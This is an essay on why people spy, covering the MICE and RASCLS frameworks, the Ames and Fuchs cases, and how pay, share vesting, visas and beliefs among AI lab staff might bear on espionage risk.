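# Money, ideology, coercion and ego: what could lead AI researchers to spy

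## How intelligence services explain why people spy

Espionage is the secret collection of information that its holders want to keep to themselves. Intelligence services can collect some of it with satellites or computer intrusions alone, but they also depend on insiders, people whose jobs give them legitimate access to secrets. An insider who secretly supplies information to a service is an agent, and the officer who recruits and manages the agent is a case officer. Through the twentieth century, services looked for agents mainly among diplomats, soldiers, weapons scientists and each other's officers. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now also hold secrets that a foreign state might want, including their training methods and model weights, the learned numbers that anyone would need to run a trained model.

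Need for money is the most obvious explanation for spying, but it fits some AI staff much better than others. Suppose two engineers at one company have the same access. The first owes $50,000 and has no savings, and the second holds company shares worth $5 million. An offer of $50,000 would clear the first engineer's debts, but the second gains or loses that much whenever the shares move by one per cent. The second engineer might still have other motives, such as a belief that the company is doing something dangerous, resentment of a manager, or fear for parents living under a government that can threaten them. The first might never consider selling anything. A security department that looked only at need would therefore watch the first engineer and overlook the second. Intelligence officers have long used a list of motives that covers these other motives as well as money.

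### MICE

The acronym MICE lists four motives for spying: money, ideology, coercion (or compromise) and ego. Nobody seems to know who coined it. Petkus (2010), in *Ethics of Human Intelligence Operations*, calls its origin uncertain and repeats an attribution to the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, while an essay on ChinaFile credits the FBI. Officers still use it. Marc Polymeropoulos, who retired from the CIA in 2019 after 26 years, discusses all four motives in Engelsberg Ideas' *The art of agent-running* and adds that agents usually had several of them.

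Money as a motive covers more than greed. *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment* (Burkett, 2013), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, includes under it whatever money can buy, such as schooling for children or a way out of a bad situation. Pyotr Popov, a lieutenant colonel in the GRU (Soviet military intelligence), sold secrets to the Americans in Vienna in 1953 to support both a wife and a mistress. Payment can also give the case officer power over the agent. During the Second World War, Elyesa Bazna, valet to the British ambassador in Ankara, sold the ambassador's secrets to Germany for banknotes that, according to Petkus, were counterfeit. His case officer later recalled counting out the notes slowly on purpose and feeling that the sight of them gave him a certain power over Bazna.

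Ideology means acting from conviction. Ana Montes, a senior analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba for more than sixteen years and drew no salary for it. Kim Philby, an officer in Britain's MI6, worked unpaid for the Soviet Union for decades. Agents' convictions need not match those of the service they spy for. Heinz Felfe spied for the Soviet Union although he had been a fervent Nazi. His past seemed to rule him out as a Soviet agent, and he rose to run counterintelligence against the Soviets at West Germany's foreign intelligence service. According to Petkus, his communist recruiters had exploited his hatred of the British and Americans, who had firebombed his home town of Dresden.

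Coercion is the use of threats, and compromise is finding or creating something to threaten a person with. The usual examples are sexual, but Petkus writes more broadly of "leveraged biography", any fact in a person's past whose exposure would hurt them. The Soviet secret police recruited informers among people who had stolen fencing for firewood during the siege of Leningrad. According to Burkett, CIA training discourages coercion because coerced agents are resentful and do just enough to escape punishment. This objection is weaker for a service that wants a single file than for one that wants years of willing work.

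Ego covers the wish for recognition and the wish for excitement. Burkett also includes revenge, giving the examples of the passed-over military officer and the intelligence officer sidelined for drinking. Other writers think resentment should be a separate category. Payne and Mienie (2023), in *RASCLS vs. Ransomware*, a paper on cybersecurity training, add grievance as a fifth motive and write the acronym as MICE+G. Taylor and Snow use a different list of money, ideology, ingratiation and disgruntlement. One practical argument for separating grievance from ego is that a vain person wants praise from whoever offers it, while someone with a grievance wants a particular wrong addressed, which an employer can sometimes do before anyone else exploits the grievance.

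The case of Oleg Penkovsky shows how loosely these categories fit. Penkovsky, a GRU colonel, spied for the CIA and MI6 in the early 1960s until the Soviet authorities caught and executed him. Burkett lists him under ideology. Polymeropoulos does much the same, reporting that Penkovsky hated the Soviet Union enough to offer to set off a small nuclear bomb in Moscow. Payne and Mienie treat him as the standard example of grievance, because he felt that his superiors had unfairly refused him promotion. Petkus suspects wounded ego, since Penkovsky asked for a general's commission in the US Army and wanted a photograph of himself in American uniform. These accounts largely agree on what Penkovsky did, but MICE provides no method for deciding which of the motives it names best explains why he did it.

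### The wartime advice against buying people

Money did not always come first on the list. The Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the CIA's wartime predecessor, gave trainees a set of steps for recruiting agents, which Burkett reproduces. The last line of the steps, in capitals, reads "Do not try to buy people".

The OSS's *Secret Intelligence Field Manual* (1944) advised officers to prefer agents with patriotic motives to agents with financial ones, and said that agents should regard pay as a reward for their work, not their reason for doing it. Officers could reimburse volunteers for their expenses and agree a fixed rate with agents who worked for gain. If they paid by results, they had to watch for invented reports, since an agent paid this way profits from any report that is accepted as information.

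This advice suited a time when the OSS was looking for agents in countries under enemy occupation, where many people already wanted to act against the occupier and mainly needed a way to do so and some protection. CIA officers in the Cold War were more often asking officials to betray their own governments, and could not rely on patriotism in the same way. Burkett writes that the warning then lost much of its force. He says that case officers today name money first when asked why people spy. What caught American spies have said about themselves gives this belief some support.

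### Burkett's objection and the six principles

Burkett, arguing from a recruiter's point of view, thinks that MICE has outlived its usefulness. It presents all four motives as weaknesses, so an officer trained on it looks for a weakness and then tries to control the agent through it. He quotes Christopher Felix, an operations officer in the years after the Second World War, who had repeatedly seen American case officers cut off an agent's funds to enforce discipline. Felix complained that if the threat worked, the agent became a mere pensioner and the information became unreliable. An agent who believes in the work may stop believing in it if he is treated as hired help. Burkett also doubts that the four motives can explain how long people spy. Resentment may lead someone to start, but he asks whether it can keep them spying for decades.

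Burkett proposes replacing MICE with six principles of persuasion from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, whose book *Influence* appeared in 1984. Burkett's colleague Steve Kleinman arranged their initials as RASCLS.

The principles are easiest to understand alongside what the CIA calls the agent recruitment cycle, which has six stages. Officers spot people who might have access to wanted information. They assess each person's access, character and motives, develop a relationship, and then ask the person to spy. They train and handle the agent through meetings, instructions and debriefings. Finally, the officer hands the agent over to a colleague or breaks off contact. Petkus, who is interested in the ethics of recruitment, observes that the early stages treat a person as a means and search for vulnerabilities, and that the friendship that the later stages rest on is to some degree false.

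Reciprocation, the first principle, is the sense of obligation people feel towards anyone who has given them something. Help with a visa, or advice on a small problem, leaves the recipient feeling indebted and gives both parties a reason to meet again. Even an apparent concession can have this effect. Cialdini tells of a Boy Scout who offered him a five-dollar circus ticket and then, when he hesitated, a chocolate bar for a dollar. Cialdini bought two bars, although he says he does not like chocolate.

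Authority is the tendency to go along with people who seem to have position, knowledge or a strong organisation behind them. The OSS told its officers that prestige counts heavily. Scarcity is the tendency to see things as more valuable when they are rare or about to disappear. In Burkett's account, the case officer presents the recruitment proposal as a brief chance for the other person to act on beliefs they have only talked about until then.

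Commitment and consistency is people's wish to act in line with what they have already said or done, especially in public or in writing. Burkett gives an example from the Korean War, when Chinese interrogators asked captured American airmen to admit that life in the United States was imperfect, then had them write the admission down, expand on it and defend it. Some eventually confessed on film to germ warfare that had not happened, and for a time believed what they had confessed. Similarly, in espionage, a harmless first disclosure, such as an internal telephone directory, makes a more serious second one feel like more of the same.

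Liking is the readiness to agree with people who resemble us, praise us or seem to understand us. It can make an agent loyal to one officer personally, and such an agent is hard to pass on to a new officer. One agent told Polymeropoulos that "really I am spying for you, not the US government". Social proof, the last of the six, is the habit of judging what is correct by watching what others do. Hearing about people who made the same choice may reassure an anxious agent.

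Burkett thinks the great advantage of RASCLS is that it rests on decades of experiments. The experiments support the general tendencies, but Cialdini studied everyday compliance, of the kind that salespeople and fundraisers seek, where people don't risk prison by agreeing. Burkett's evidence from espionage is also weaker than his evidence from psychology. He takes agents who are known to have cooperated and finds the principles at work in their cases. Popov, for instance, thought his CIA case officer resembled his own older brother. Almost any long association between two people will include some favours, flattery and habit, so finding them afterwards does not show that they caused the cooperation. A fairer test would compare successful approaches with failed ones, but Burkett includes no failed ones.

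Historians have nonetheless found the six principles useful for re-examining old cases. John Cairncross, identified in 1990 as the fifth member of the Cambridge spy ring, has usually been seen as simply an ideological communist. Smith (2022), in *John Cairncross, RASCLS and a Reassessment of His Motives*, uses Cialdini's model to argue that his attitude to British social and political norms made him susceptible to Soviet recruitment.

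### Aldrich Ames: a single sale that became nine years

Burkett's main example is Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer. In 1985 he was a branch chief in Soviet counterintelligence, so he could find out who was spying for the CIA inside the Soviet services. The Senate Intelligence Committee (1994) reconstructed his finances after his arrest. When he separated from his first wife, he agreed to pay her $12,600 in instalments and take on $33,350 of debts, and he feared bankruptcy. He later told the committee's chairman that it was "not a truly desperate situation".

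On 16 April 1985 Ames walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington and left an envelope for the senior KGB officer there. In it he described two or three Soviets who had offered their services to the CIA. Since the CIA believed the KGB controlled these men, Ames considered the information "essentially valueless", useful only for proving who he was. He asked for $50,000 and received it in cash on 17 May. He said he thought of this as a "one time deal".

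On 13 June Ames handed over documents identifying more than ten of the most important CIA and FBI sources on Soviet affairs. The Soviet authorities later executed several of the CIA's best agents, and Ames went on spying until his arrest in 1994. The Associated Press reported that he died in prison in January 2026, aged 84.

Burkett relies on the memoir of Victor Cherkashin, the KGB's counterintelligence chief at the embassy, for what happened between the cash and the list of names. Cherkashin writes that he made no threats. He told Ames that the KGB's one concern was Ames's safety, and that it could not protect him without knowing who might inform the CIA about him. Ames then took out a notepad and wrote down the names. Burkett sees the flattery as an example of liking, the partnership to keep Ames safe as authority and reciprocation, and the steady pay that followed as commitment and consistency.

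The Senate Intelligence Committee, drawing on interviews with Ames, gives a different account. It reports that he delivered the documents to a Soviet diplomat through an existing lunch arrangement, without any prompting from the KGB or promise of more money. Ames could not fully explain why he did it. He spoke of having crossed a line and being unable to go back, and said of the weeks after the payment that "it was as if I were sleepwalking". His underlying belief was that there was "as much money as I could ever use". He also admitted that he wanted to remove the people best placed to expose him.

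Neither Cherkashin nor Ames is a reliable witness. Cherkashin was describing his own professional success, and he published his account twenty years later. The FBI agent who ran the investigation told Smithsonian Magazine (2015) that three of the agents Ames said he betrayed on 13 June had already come under suspicion in May, so either Ames misdated the betrayal or someone else had betrayed them first. Both versions include the fear of exposure by the CIA's sources in the KGB, but in Cherkashin's a skilled officer exploits that fear, while in the committee's Ames acts on it without prompting.

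The case partly supports Burkett. A debt of that size cannot explain nine years of spying, and taking the first step plainly made the next one easier. But money still mattered. Ames received between $20,000 and $50,000 at a time, and in late 1985 the KGB told him that it would pay him a further $2 million and hold it for him. He said that promise "sealed his cooperation".

### Motive, lever and later justification

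Part of the difficulty is that people use the word "motive" for several things. Strictly, a motive is what a person acts on. A lever is something a recruiter can use to influence that person, even if it has never influenced them before. Debt, a sick relative and a stalled career are all levers, and many people have all three and betray nobody. In April 1985 Ames's debts were a potential lever, but no KGB officer had used them, because he acted on them himself.

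Petkus notes that some services, such as Chinese military and civilian intelligence, approach people on the basis of shared ethnicity or religion. This describes how those services choose their targets and is no evidence that the people they approach are inclined to agree. Treating it as such evidence would be unfair as well as inaccurate.

A justification is the account a person gives afterwards, and it tends to flatter them. Ames called his first approach "a scam to get money from the KGB", which casts him as a trickster and the KGB as his victim. Penkovsky called himself a soldier for freedom, and Petkus thinks this may have been easier to say than that the army had slighted him. Most evidence about motive comes from such statements, made by people who may want a lighter sentence or a better reputation, or from their handlers' memoirs. Some cases have even less evidence. Roderick Bailey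 re-examined the case of Uren, who worked for Britain's Special Operations Executive during the Second World War and was found to have disclosed secret information, and concluded that many later claims about Uren's motives lack convincing evidence.

The recruitment cycle assumes that the officer finds the agent, but a volunteer, or walk-in, has already decided to spy before making contact. Services distrust such people. The OSS manual told officers to be particularly wary of unsolicited offers, which might come from the enemy's police. MICE can be applied to a volunteer before anyone has persuaded him, as with Ames, who wanted money on the morning of 16 April. RASCLS describes what one person does to persuade another, so it becomes relevant to Ames only once the KGB has replied, except to the extent that he had persuaded himself.

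MICE addresses why someone might spy, and RASCLS addresses how someone else moves them towards spying or keeps them at it, so it seems a mistake to treat RASCLS as a replacement for MICE, as Burkett does. A person with a strong motive may never meet a recruiter, and a skilled recruiter can draw in someone who had no thought of spying when they met. The engineer with $5 million in shares is a poor prospect for a cash offer, but might still respond to many months of professional admiration from a supposed colleague who never mentions money, or might one day decide alone that the company's secrets ought to be public. Monitoring outside contacts could catch the supposed colleague's approach but would miss a decision the engineer made alone.

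When the facts of a case are in dispute, five questions help to keep these things apart:

- Who made the first move, the insider or somebody acting for the recipient?
- What did the recipient offer, and did the offer change with time?
- What did the insider already want before any offer came?
- What has a court, a guilty plea or a contemporary document established, and what rests on an accusation, on the insider's own word or on an observer's guess?
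- What carries over to people who work on AI?

Spying rarely has a single explanation. Ames was in debt on a salary of less than $70,000 a year, but debt is a poor guide to why an engineer with a fortune in shares might spy. Other parts of his story had nothing to do with his income. His superiors had approved his meetings with a Soviet official, and when he failed to file reports, nobody insisted on them. He carried several pounds of secret messages out of the CIA's headquarters in plastic bags, knowing that the guards no longer checked what employees took home.

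## What AI staff earn, where they come from and what they believe

An engineer with $5 million in company shares would now be in the poorer half of the staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. Most people who work on AI are far less wealthy. The field also includes engineers at smaller companies, university researchers and contractors paid by the hour to grade models' answers, and what could lead one of these people to spy may have no effect on another.

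### Salaries

American technology companies seldom publish salaries, but they must report them to the Department of Labor when they sponsor foreign staff for the H-1B, the main US visa for specialised workers. Many of the public figures on base pay come from these filings. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, pays research scientists between $245,000 and $685,000, according to *Here's How Much Money OpenAI Employees Make* (Shibu, 2026). *OpenAI OpCo, LLC H1B Salaries* (Ellis, 2026), a compilation of the company's filings, gives a median of $360,000 for research scientists and $255,000 for software engineers. Anthropic offered research engineers as much as $690,000, according to *What top US tech firms pay their employees* (Nguyen, 2025). These figures exclude shares and bonuses and cover only sponsored posts. But US law requires employers to pay sponsored workers at least as much as comparable colleagues,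 so the figures are probably a fair guide to what other staff earn.

Ordinary engineers at leading labs earn little more in base pay than engineers elsewhere. Software engineers at lesser-known start-ups worth over $1 billion commonly earn around $250,000, according to Nguyen, which is almost as much as the median software engineer in OpenAI's filings. Most of the difference in total pay comes from shares and bonuses. In August 2025 OpenAI gave members of its research and engineering teams one-time bonuses, some worth several million dollars, according to Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper.

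University researchers and contractors earn far less. The US National Institutes of Health set the stipend for a starting postdoctoral researcher on its training grants at $62,232 in 2025. Many American universities use that figure as a benchmark, although computer scientists can often get more. The Guardian reported in September 2025 that contractors who rated answers from Google's AI for an outside firm started at $16 an hour, or about $33,000 a year for full-time work. A payment of $50,000 would be about seven weeks' salary for OpenAI's median research scientist and about eighteen months' wages for the contractor. The contractor would usually have much less to sell, since rating a model's answers does not require access to its weights.

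### Vesting, and shares that staff cannot sell

OpenAI's share-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across a staff of about 4,000, according to *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026). After adjusting for inflation, that was about six times Google's average around the time Google went public.

Employees come to own such grants over time through vesting, which usually depends on staying in the job. Suppose a company promises an engineer shares worth $2 million over four years, with a "cliff" of twelve months. She gets nothing if she leaves after eleven months, but at twelve months she owns shares worth $500,000, and the rest follow in instalments. Twelve months is the industry's standard cliff (Nusca, 2025, *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*). OpenAI cut its cliff to six months in April 2025 and reportedly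 told staff in December that it would drop it altogether, so that new employees would take risks without fearing dismissal before their first shares arrived.

Vesting gives an employer a hold over its staff, because anyone who loses the job usually forfeits whatever has not yet vested. Dropping the cliff weakens this hold a little in the first months. It also gives new employees something of their own to lose almost at once.

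Even vested shares may be impossible to sell, because a private company's shares have no public market and the company generally controls who can buy them. Wilson (2026) points out in *AI liquidity* that staff may still owe tax on their shares before they can sell any. Someone worth several million dollars on paper can therefore struggle to pay a tax bill, and a security department that assumed wealthy staff had no money problems would miss this.

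Labs relieve the pressure with tender offers, organised sales in which investors or the company itself buy shares from staff. Wilson, citing an estimate by The Information, reports that early employees and investors at OpenAI and Anthropic sold about $14 billion of shares privately in the five years to June 2026. OpenAI's employees received more than $9 billion of that, through at least eight sales. In the largest, in October 2025, more than 600 current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of shares. They had to have held the shares for at least two years, and about 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*. Those 75 received about a third of the money, and the others averaged roughly $8 million each. In August 2026 OpenAI bought back about $7 billion more, according to *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股* by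 the Chinese financial site 金融界 (2026).

Many of OpenAI's longer-serving staff therefore have millions in cash, but those who joined in 2025 could not take part in that October's sale. At Anthropic, investors were ready to buy $5 billion to $6 billion of staff shares in early 2026, but employees sold less than that. 金融界 suggests that some were waiting for a better price after the company listed, which would mean they were not desperate for money.

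### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports from the company's registration papers that employees held about 1.8 billion options, which are rights to buy a share at a fixed price, and more than 1.1 billion other share awards. The options' fixed price averaged $2.91, so at the offer price of $83 each option was worth about $80. In total, the options were worth about $144 billion and the other awards at least $91 billion. *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million* (Fore, 2026) gives a slightly lower total of $232 billion, or about $44 million for each of the company's 5,300 employees.

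Few employees are close to that average, because early recruits hold so much of the total. Cameron reports estimates from a model by Hill.com in which up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million and 600 hold more than $100 million. Fore cites a lower CNBC count of 400 or more for the group above $100 million. IANS's *Anthropic IPO creates over 5,000 of its employee millionaires* (2026) puts the number above $1 million at roughly 5,100, or 96 per cent of the workforce, which leaves about 200 people who are not millionaires even on paper. On these estimates, the median employee has somewhat more than $10 million.

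Staff cannot yet access much of this wealth. Anthropic had fewer than 1,000 employees at the end of 2024, according to IANS, so more than four in five have joined since. On an ordinary four-year vesting schedule, none of them would yet own half of their first grant. A lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a set time after a listing, also restricts sales of vested shares. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 per cent of their stock on the first day, and Fore reports that another 35 per cent becomes eligible for sale after the company announces its 2026 results. According to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), the timetable for all holders has releases on four dates between 15 December and 2 February, a much larger one after the annual results, and more over the following year.

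The share price can also fall while employees wait to sell. Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day and $88.30 on their second, so a holding worth $10 million on Thursday evening was worth about $9.1 million a day later. Employees at Google and Meta, whose shares have traded publicly for years, worry less about this because they can usually sell soon after their shares vest.

### Where staff come from

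The leading labs do not routinely publish their employees' countries of birth, and visa filings cannot show what share of staff were born abroad. By Ellis' count, OpenAI's filings in 2026 covered 411 positions for software engineers, 188 for research scientists and 187 for AI systems engineers, which are large numbers for a company of a few thousand people. But one person can appear in more than one filing, some positions stay empty, and immigrants who have become permanent residents or citizens do not appear.

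*The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, published in 2024 by MacroPolo, then the Paulson Institute's think tank, is the best-known estimate of where elite AI researchers come from. It covers researchers who had papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2022, and assigns each a country of origin based on where they took their first degree. By this measure, 38 per cent of top researchers working at American institutions came from China and 37 per cent from the United States. The method counts a person born in Shanghai who took a first degree in California as American, so it may well understate the foreign-born share. The estimate also includes researchers at both universities and companies, and its data predate most of the hiring that followed ChatGPT.

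Evidence from inside a lab is more limited but consistent with this. When Meta named the first eleven recruits to its Superintelligence Lab in 2025, all were immigrants and seven came from China, according to The New York Times. Eleven famous recruits are not a representative sample of a workforce of thousands, and these shares could be quite different among security, sales or policy staff.

Some of these people need their job to stay in the country. In 2025, Nguyen described a lottery that admitted 85,000 H-1B workers to the US each year. Each visa depends on a sponsoring employer, and workers who lose the job normally have up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave. Permanent residence removes this dependence, but applicants born in India or China often wait years for it because of annual limits by country of birth. Senior researchers may qualify for faster routes, so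 the dependence probably affects junior staff most.

A researcher in this position who loses the job could lose unvested shares and the right to stay within the same two months. That risk is a strong reason to follow the rules, but it could also be used to threaten the researcher. Because it is the employer and the US government that can end a visa, a foreign service would have to use the risk indirectly, for example by threatening to expose a small breach the researcher had already committed. A foreign government is more likely to have power of its own over a researcher through relatives who still live within its reach, although many researchers born abroad have no relatives in danger. Anthropic's registration papers warn investors that state-backed actors could put pressure on employees after they join, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin,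 2026).

### What AI researchers believe

Employees' convictions matter to espionage when they clash with what their employer does, and AI researchers hold many that might. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and industry leaders signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The list of signatures doesn't show how many people declined to sign, so it can't replace a survey. Many people outside AI research share the belief. When YouGov put the same wording to 1,001 US voters that July, 70 per cent agreed.

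*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024), the largest survey of AI researchers, gives a better idea of the range of opinion. In October 2023 it surveyed people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied, about 15 per cent of those invited. When asked how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, the median respondent said 5 per cent. Depending on how the question was put, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. People who care about the subject may have been more likely to reply, although the invitation did not present the survey as being about extinction.

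Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as resources. People can evidently agree with a general statement of concern while knowing little about the arguments behind it, and such people seem unlikely to risk prison over those arguments.

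The best evidence on researchers' views of openness and military work is older. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung, Kahn and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of researchers who had papers accepted at two leading machine-learning conferences. It received 524 responses in autumn 2019, a response rate of 17 per cent. Respondents overwhelmingly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but far fewer objected to work on military logistics. A strong majority thought that institutions should review research for possible harms before publishing it. Respondents were also much more likely to say that researchers should always share a description of their methods than that they should always share the trained model, so support for open science did not necessarily extend to releasing model weights to everyone.

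The same researchers asked whom respondents trusted to develop AI in the public interest. Respondents expressed high trust in international and scientific organisations and low trust in national militaries and Chinese technology companies. These answers measure feelings about national rivalry only indirectly, because a person can distrust both the Pentagon and a Chinese company and still want their own country to win.

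This evidence covers lab employees poorly. The two conference surveys were open to authors who worked for companies, but neither drew a representative sample of any lab's staff. Labs now publish less of their most valuable work, so a sample of conference authors is likely to miss many of the people with the most sensitive access. Field collected no personal information, so it is hard to tell who answered. Some lab employees have made their views public under their own names, which is close to the opposite of spying. In July 2026 staff at OpenAI and Anthropic jointly called on the United States to control the pace of AI development, according to Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site.

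Companies also recruit partly on conviction. Fore reports that Anthropic has increasingly tried to hire people who care more about the work than the money, and the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) commits it to developing advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Employees who joined for that purpose may be hard to bribe, but they may also feel unusually betrayed if they decide the company has abandoned that purpose.

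### What these facts predict

If need is the main reason people sell secrets, cash should work best on contractors, junior university researchers and new employees with large tax bills or shares they cannot sell, and poorly on a researcher who has already sold $8 million of stock. A rich or well-paid insider who sold secrets for money would be evidence against this, and Peter Williams, a manager at a defence contractor, is an obvious test case. Money might also work in forms that do not look like a bribe, such as funding for the researcher's own company.

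Researchers who spy for ideological reasons are probably more likely to volunteer than to be recruited, because someone with strong views about AI does not need a case officer to provide a motive. Their beliefs probably also affect where the secrets go. Someone who believes in open science has a reason to publish them, and someone frightened of AI has a reason to warn a regulator or a journalist. Secretly giving them to one foreign state makes sense mainly to someone who wants that state to catch up or thinks a balance of power would be safer.

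The risk of coercion should depend more on whether a government can threaten a researcher's relatives, or the researcher during a visit home, than on nationality itself. Wealth should offer limited protection, since money cannot always get a parent out of the country. If coercion is common, there should be cases of people who had no debts and no sympathy for a government but cooperated with it after threats.

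At the richest labs, ego and grievance may be the most likely motives for spying. An engineer can be a hundred times richer than a colleague who does the same work because he joined three years earlier, and secrecy can keep both from publishing the results that would make their names. If this is right, the cases should include people who responded to praise, an invitation to lecture or the offer of their own laboratory before anyone mentioned payment, and people who left with secrets after an employer had passed them over.

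## Klaus Fuchs: spying from political conviction

Klaus Fuchs (1911–1988) was a German-born physicist who worked on the first atomic bombs and passed their secrets to the Soviet Union from 1941 to 1949. He fits the prediction that ideological spies tend to volunteer, and he took very little money. When he confessed, he gave an unusually full account of his reasons.

### From Kiel to Los Alamos

Fuchs's father was a Lutheran pastor and Social Democrat who later became a Quaker. Fuchs joined the Social Democrats as a student. They expelled him in 1932 for offering to speak for the Communist candidate for president, and he joined the Communist Party. Nazis once beat him up and threw him into a river. In February 1933, on a train to Berlin, he read that the Reichstag had burned down. He guessed that the Nazis would blame their opponents, took the hammer-and-sickle badge off his coat and went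 into hiding. The Nazis later imprisoned his father, his brother and one of his sisters.

He reached England that September and took doctorates at Bristol and Edinburgh. In 1940 Britain interned him as an enemy alien and shipped him to Canada, where he joined a communist discussion group in the camp. He was back in Edinburgh by January 1941. That May, Rudolf Peierls, another refugee from Germany, asked him to come to Birmingham to help with war work, which turned out to be the British atomic bomb project. British officials had a Gestapo report that named Fuchs as a communist, but they could not check it and gave him access.

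Fuchs moved to New York in December 1943 to work on gaseous diffusion, a way of separating the uranium needed for a bomb by forcing a gas through porous barriers. In August 1944 he joined the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, where scientists were designing the bombs. Hans Bethe, who ran its theoretical division, called him one of the most valuable men there. In 1946 he returned to Britain and became head of theoretical physics at Harwell, the country's new atomic research centre.

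### Who made the first move

Fuchs contacted the Soviets on his own initiative. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a report to the US Congress, reprints the part of his confession that a British court heard. Once he learned the purpose of the work in Birmingham, he said, he "decided to inform Russia" and made contact through a member of the Communist Party. William Skardon, the MI5 officer who questioned him, told the court that nobody had approached Fuchs first. The National Archives in London, summarising MI5's released file, likewise says he "volunteered his services". This summary is weak corroboration, though, because most of what MI5 knew about the first contact came from Fuchs.

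The party member was Jürgen Kuczynski, an economist who had helped to organise the exiled German communists in Britain. He put Fuchs in touch with Simon Kremer, a GRU officer at the Soviet embassy. A Soviet file quoted in Spartacus Educational's *Klaus Fuchs* lists Fuchs as a source from August 1941, on Kuczynski's recommendation. That sounds more like recruitment, but it is compatible with Fuchs's version if Fuchs approached Kuczynski, who then vouched for him. Fuchs also had a reason to leave Kuczynski out of his account. In the extract published as The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses*, he doubted that he could give away the intermediaries, people "whom I trusted with my life".

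Fuchs told Skardon that he began spying in 1942. The Soviet date is more damaging to him, because it means he was already a spy when he swore allegiance to the king and became a British subject in the summer of 1942. It also puts his offer about two months after Germany invaded the Soviet Union. Fuchs said he had believed that the Western allies were deliberately letting Germany and Russia fight each other to death.

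### What he passed, and how much it helped

After three meetings Kremer handed Fuchs over to Jürgen's sister Ursula Kuczynski, an experienced GRU officer code-named Sonya. In America Fuchs's courier was Harry Gold, a chemist from Philadelphia who worked for the Soviet Union's civilian intelligence service. From 1947 Fuchs met Alexander Feklisov, a case officer in London.

Fuchs said he had first meant only to tell the Soviets that work on a bomb was under way. When they asked for details, he gave them mainly his own calculations. At Los Alamos he went much further and gave them the design of the plutonium bomb, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it detonates. He considered this the worst thing he had done. His material included a sketch with the main dimensions, the amounts of plutonium and uranium that a bomb needed, and rough American production rates. After the war he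 added what he knew about early work on the hydrogen bomb.

Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the American project, and Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, both thought Fuchs might have saved the Soviets about a year. Fuchs himself estimated at least a year. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated at least 18 months for Fuchs and three other men combined. One of the three was Bruno Pontecorvo, who had fled to the Soviet Union, though nobody had proved he was a spy. According to an account in Salon (2017), the Soviet physicist Flerov told a visitor that the spies had saved one or two years at most, but he had an interest in giving Soviet scientists the credit.

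Historians often estimate that Fuchs's spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years, but Soviet records have made the question harder. Lavrenti Beria, who ran the Soviet bomb project, distrusted his spies. Andrew Cook, in *Radioactive Leak*, writes that in 1941 Beria suspected the reports of Western atomic research were a trick to draw the Soviet Union into a costly dead end. Material from John Cairncross, and later from a source inside the British project, helped change his mind. Even then, according to the historian David Holloway, Beria used the intelligence mainly to check his own scientists, most of whom never knew it existed and worked the results out again. The supply of uranium also limited how quickly they could build a bomb, so a finished design could save a year only if there was enough material to use it a year earlier. What Fuchs passed on about the hydrogen bomb probably helped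 even less, since the design he knew did not work.

### The confession

The Scientist's *The Fuchs Case* recounts that in 1949 American codebreakers working on wartime Soviet cables found a report by Fuchs. NOVA Online's *Read Venona Intercepts* reproduces another cable, about a meeting in early 1944 between "Rest" and "Goose", the code names of Fuchs and Gold. Prosecutors could not produce the cables in court without revealing that the Americans had broken the code, so they needed Fuchs to confess.

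Fuchs denied everything when Skardon first questioned him in December 1949. On 24 January 1950 he went over his life story again and told Skardon that he would never be persuaded to talk, but changed his mind after lunch. He dictated a statement three days later. He pleaded guilty on 1 March, and the judge sentenced him to 14 years, the maximum, after a hearing of less than ninety minutes. He could not be tried for treason, because the Soviet Union had been an ally when he helped it.

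Fuchs was convicted solely on his confession, according to The National Archives. Nancy Thorndike Greenspan reports in her biography *Atomic Spy* (2020) that Skardon had told Fuchs he might keep his job if he admitted what he had done. The signed statement mentions "the chance of admitting it and staying at Harwell", but his lawyer did not raise this in court. The decoded cables support Fuchs's account of his actions, but there is no similar check on his account of his motives, and he had some hope of pleasing his questioners.

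Fuchs said that he had used Marxist philosophy to divide his mind into two compartments. In one he could be relaxed and friendly with colleagues, because he trusted the other to stop him before he gave himself away. He called this "a controlled schizophrenia", meaning deliberate self-control rather than the illness. It seems to have worked. Bethe, who considered him a friend, said afterwards that if Fuchs was a spy he had played his role perfectly. Harwell's security officer had thought him exceptionally careful about secrets.

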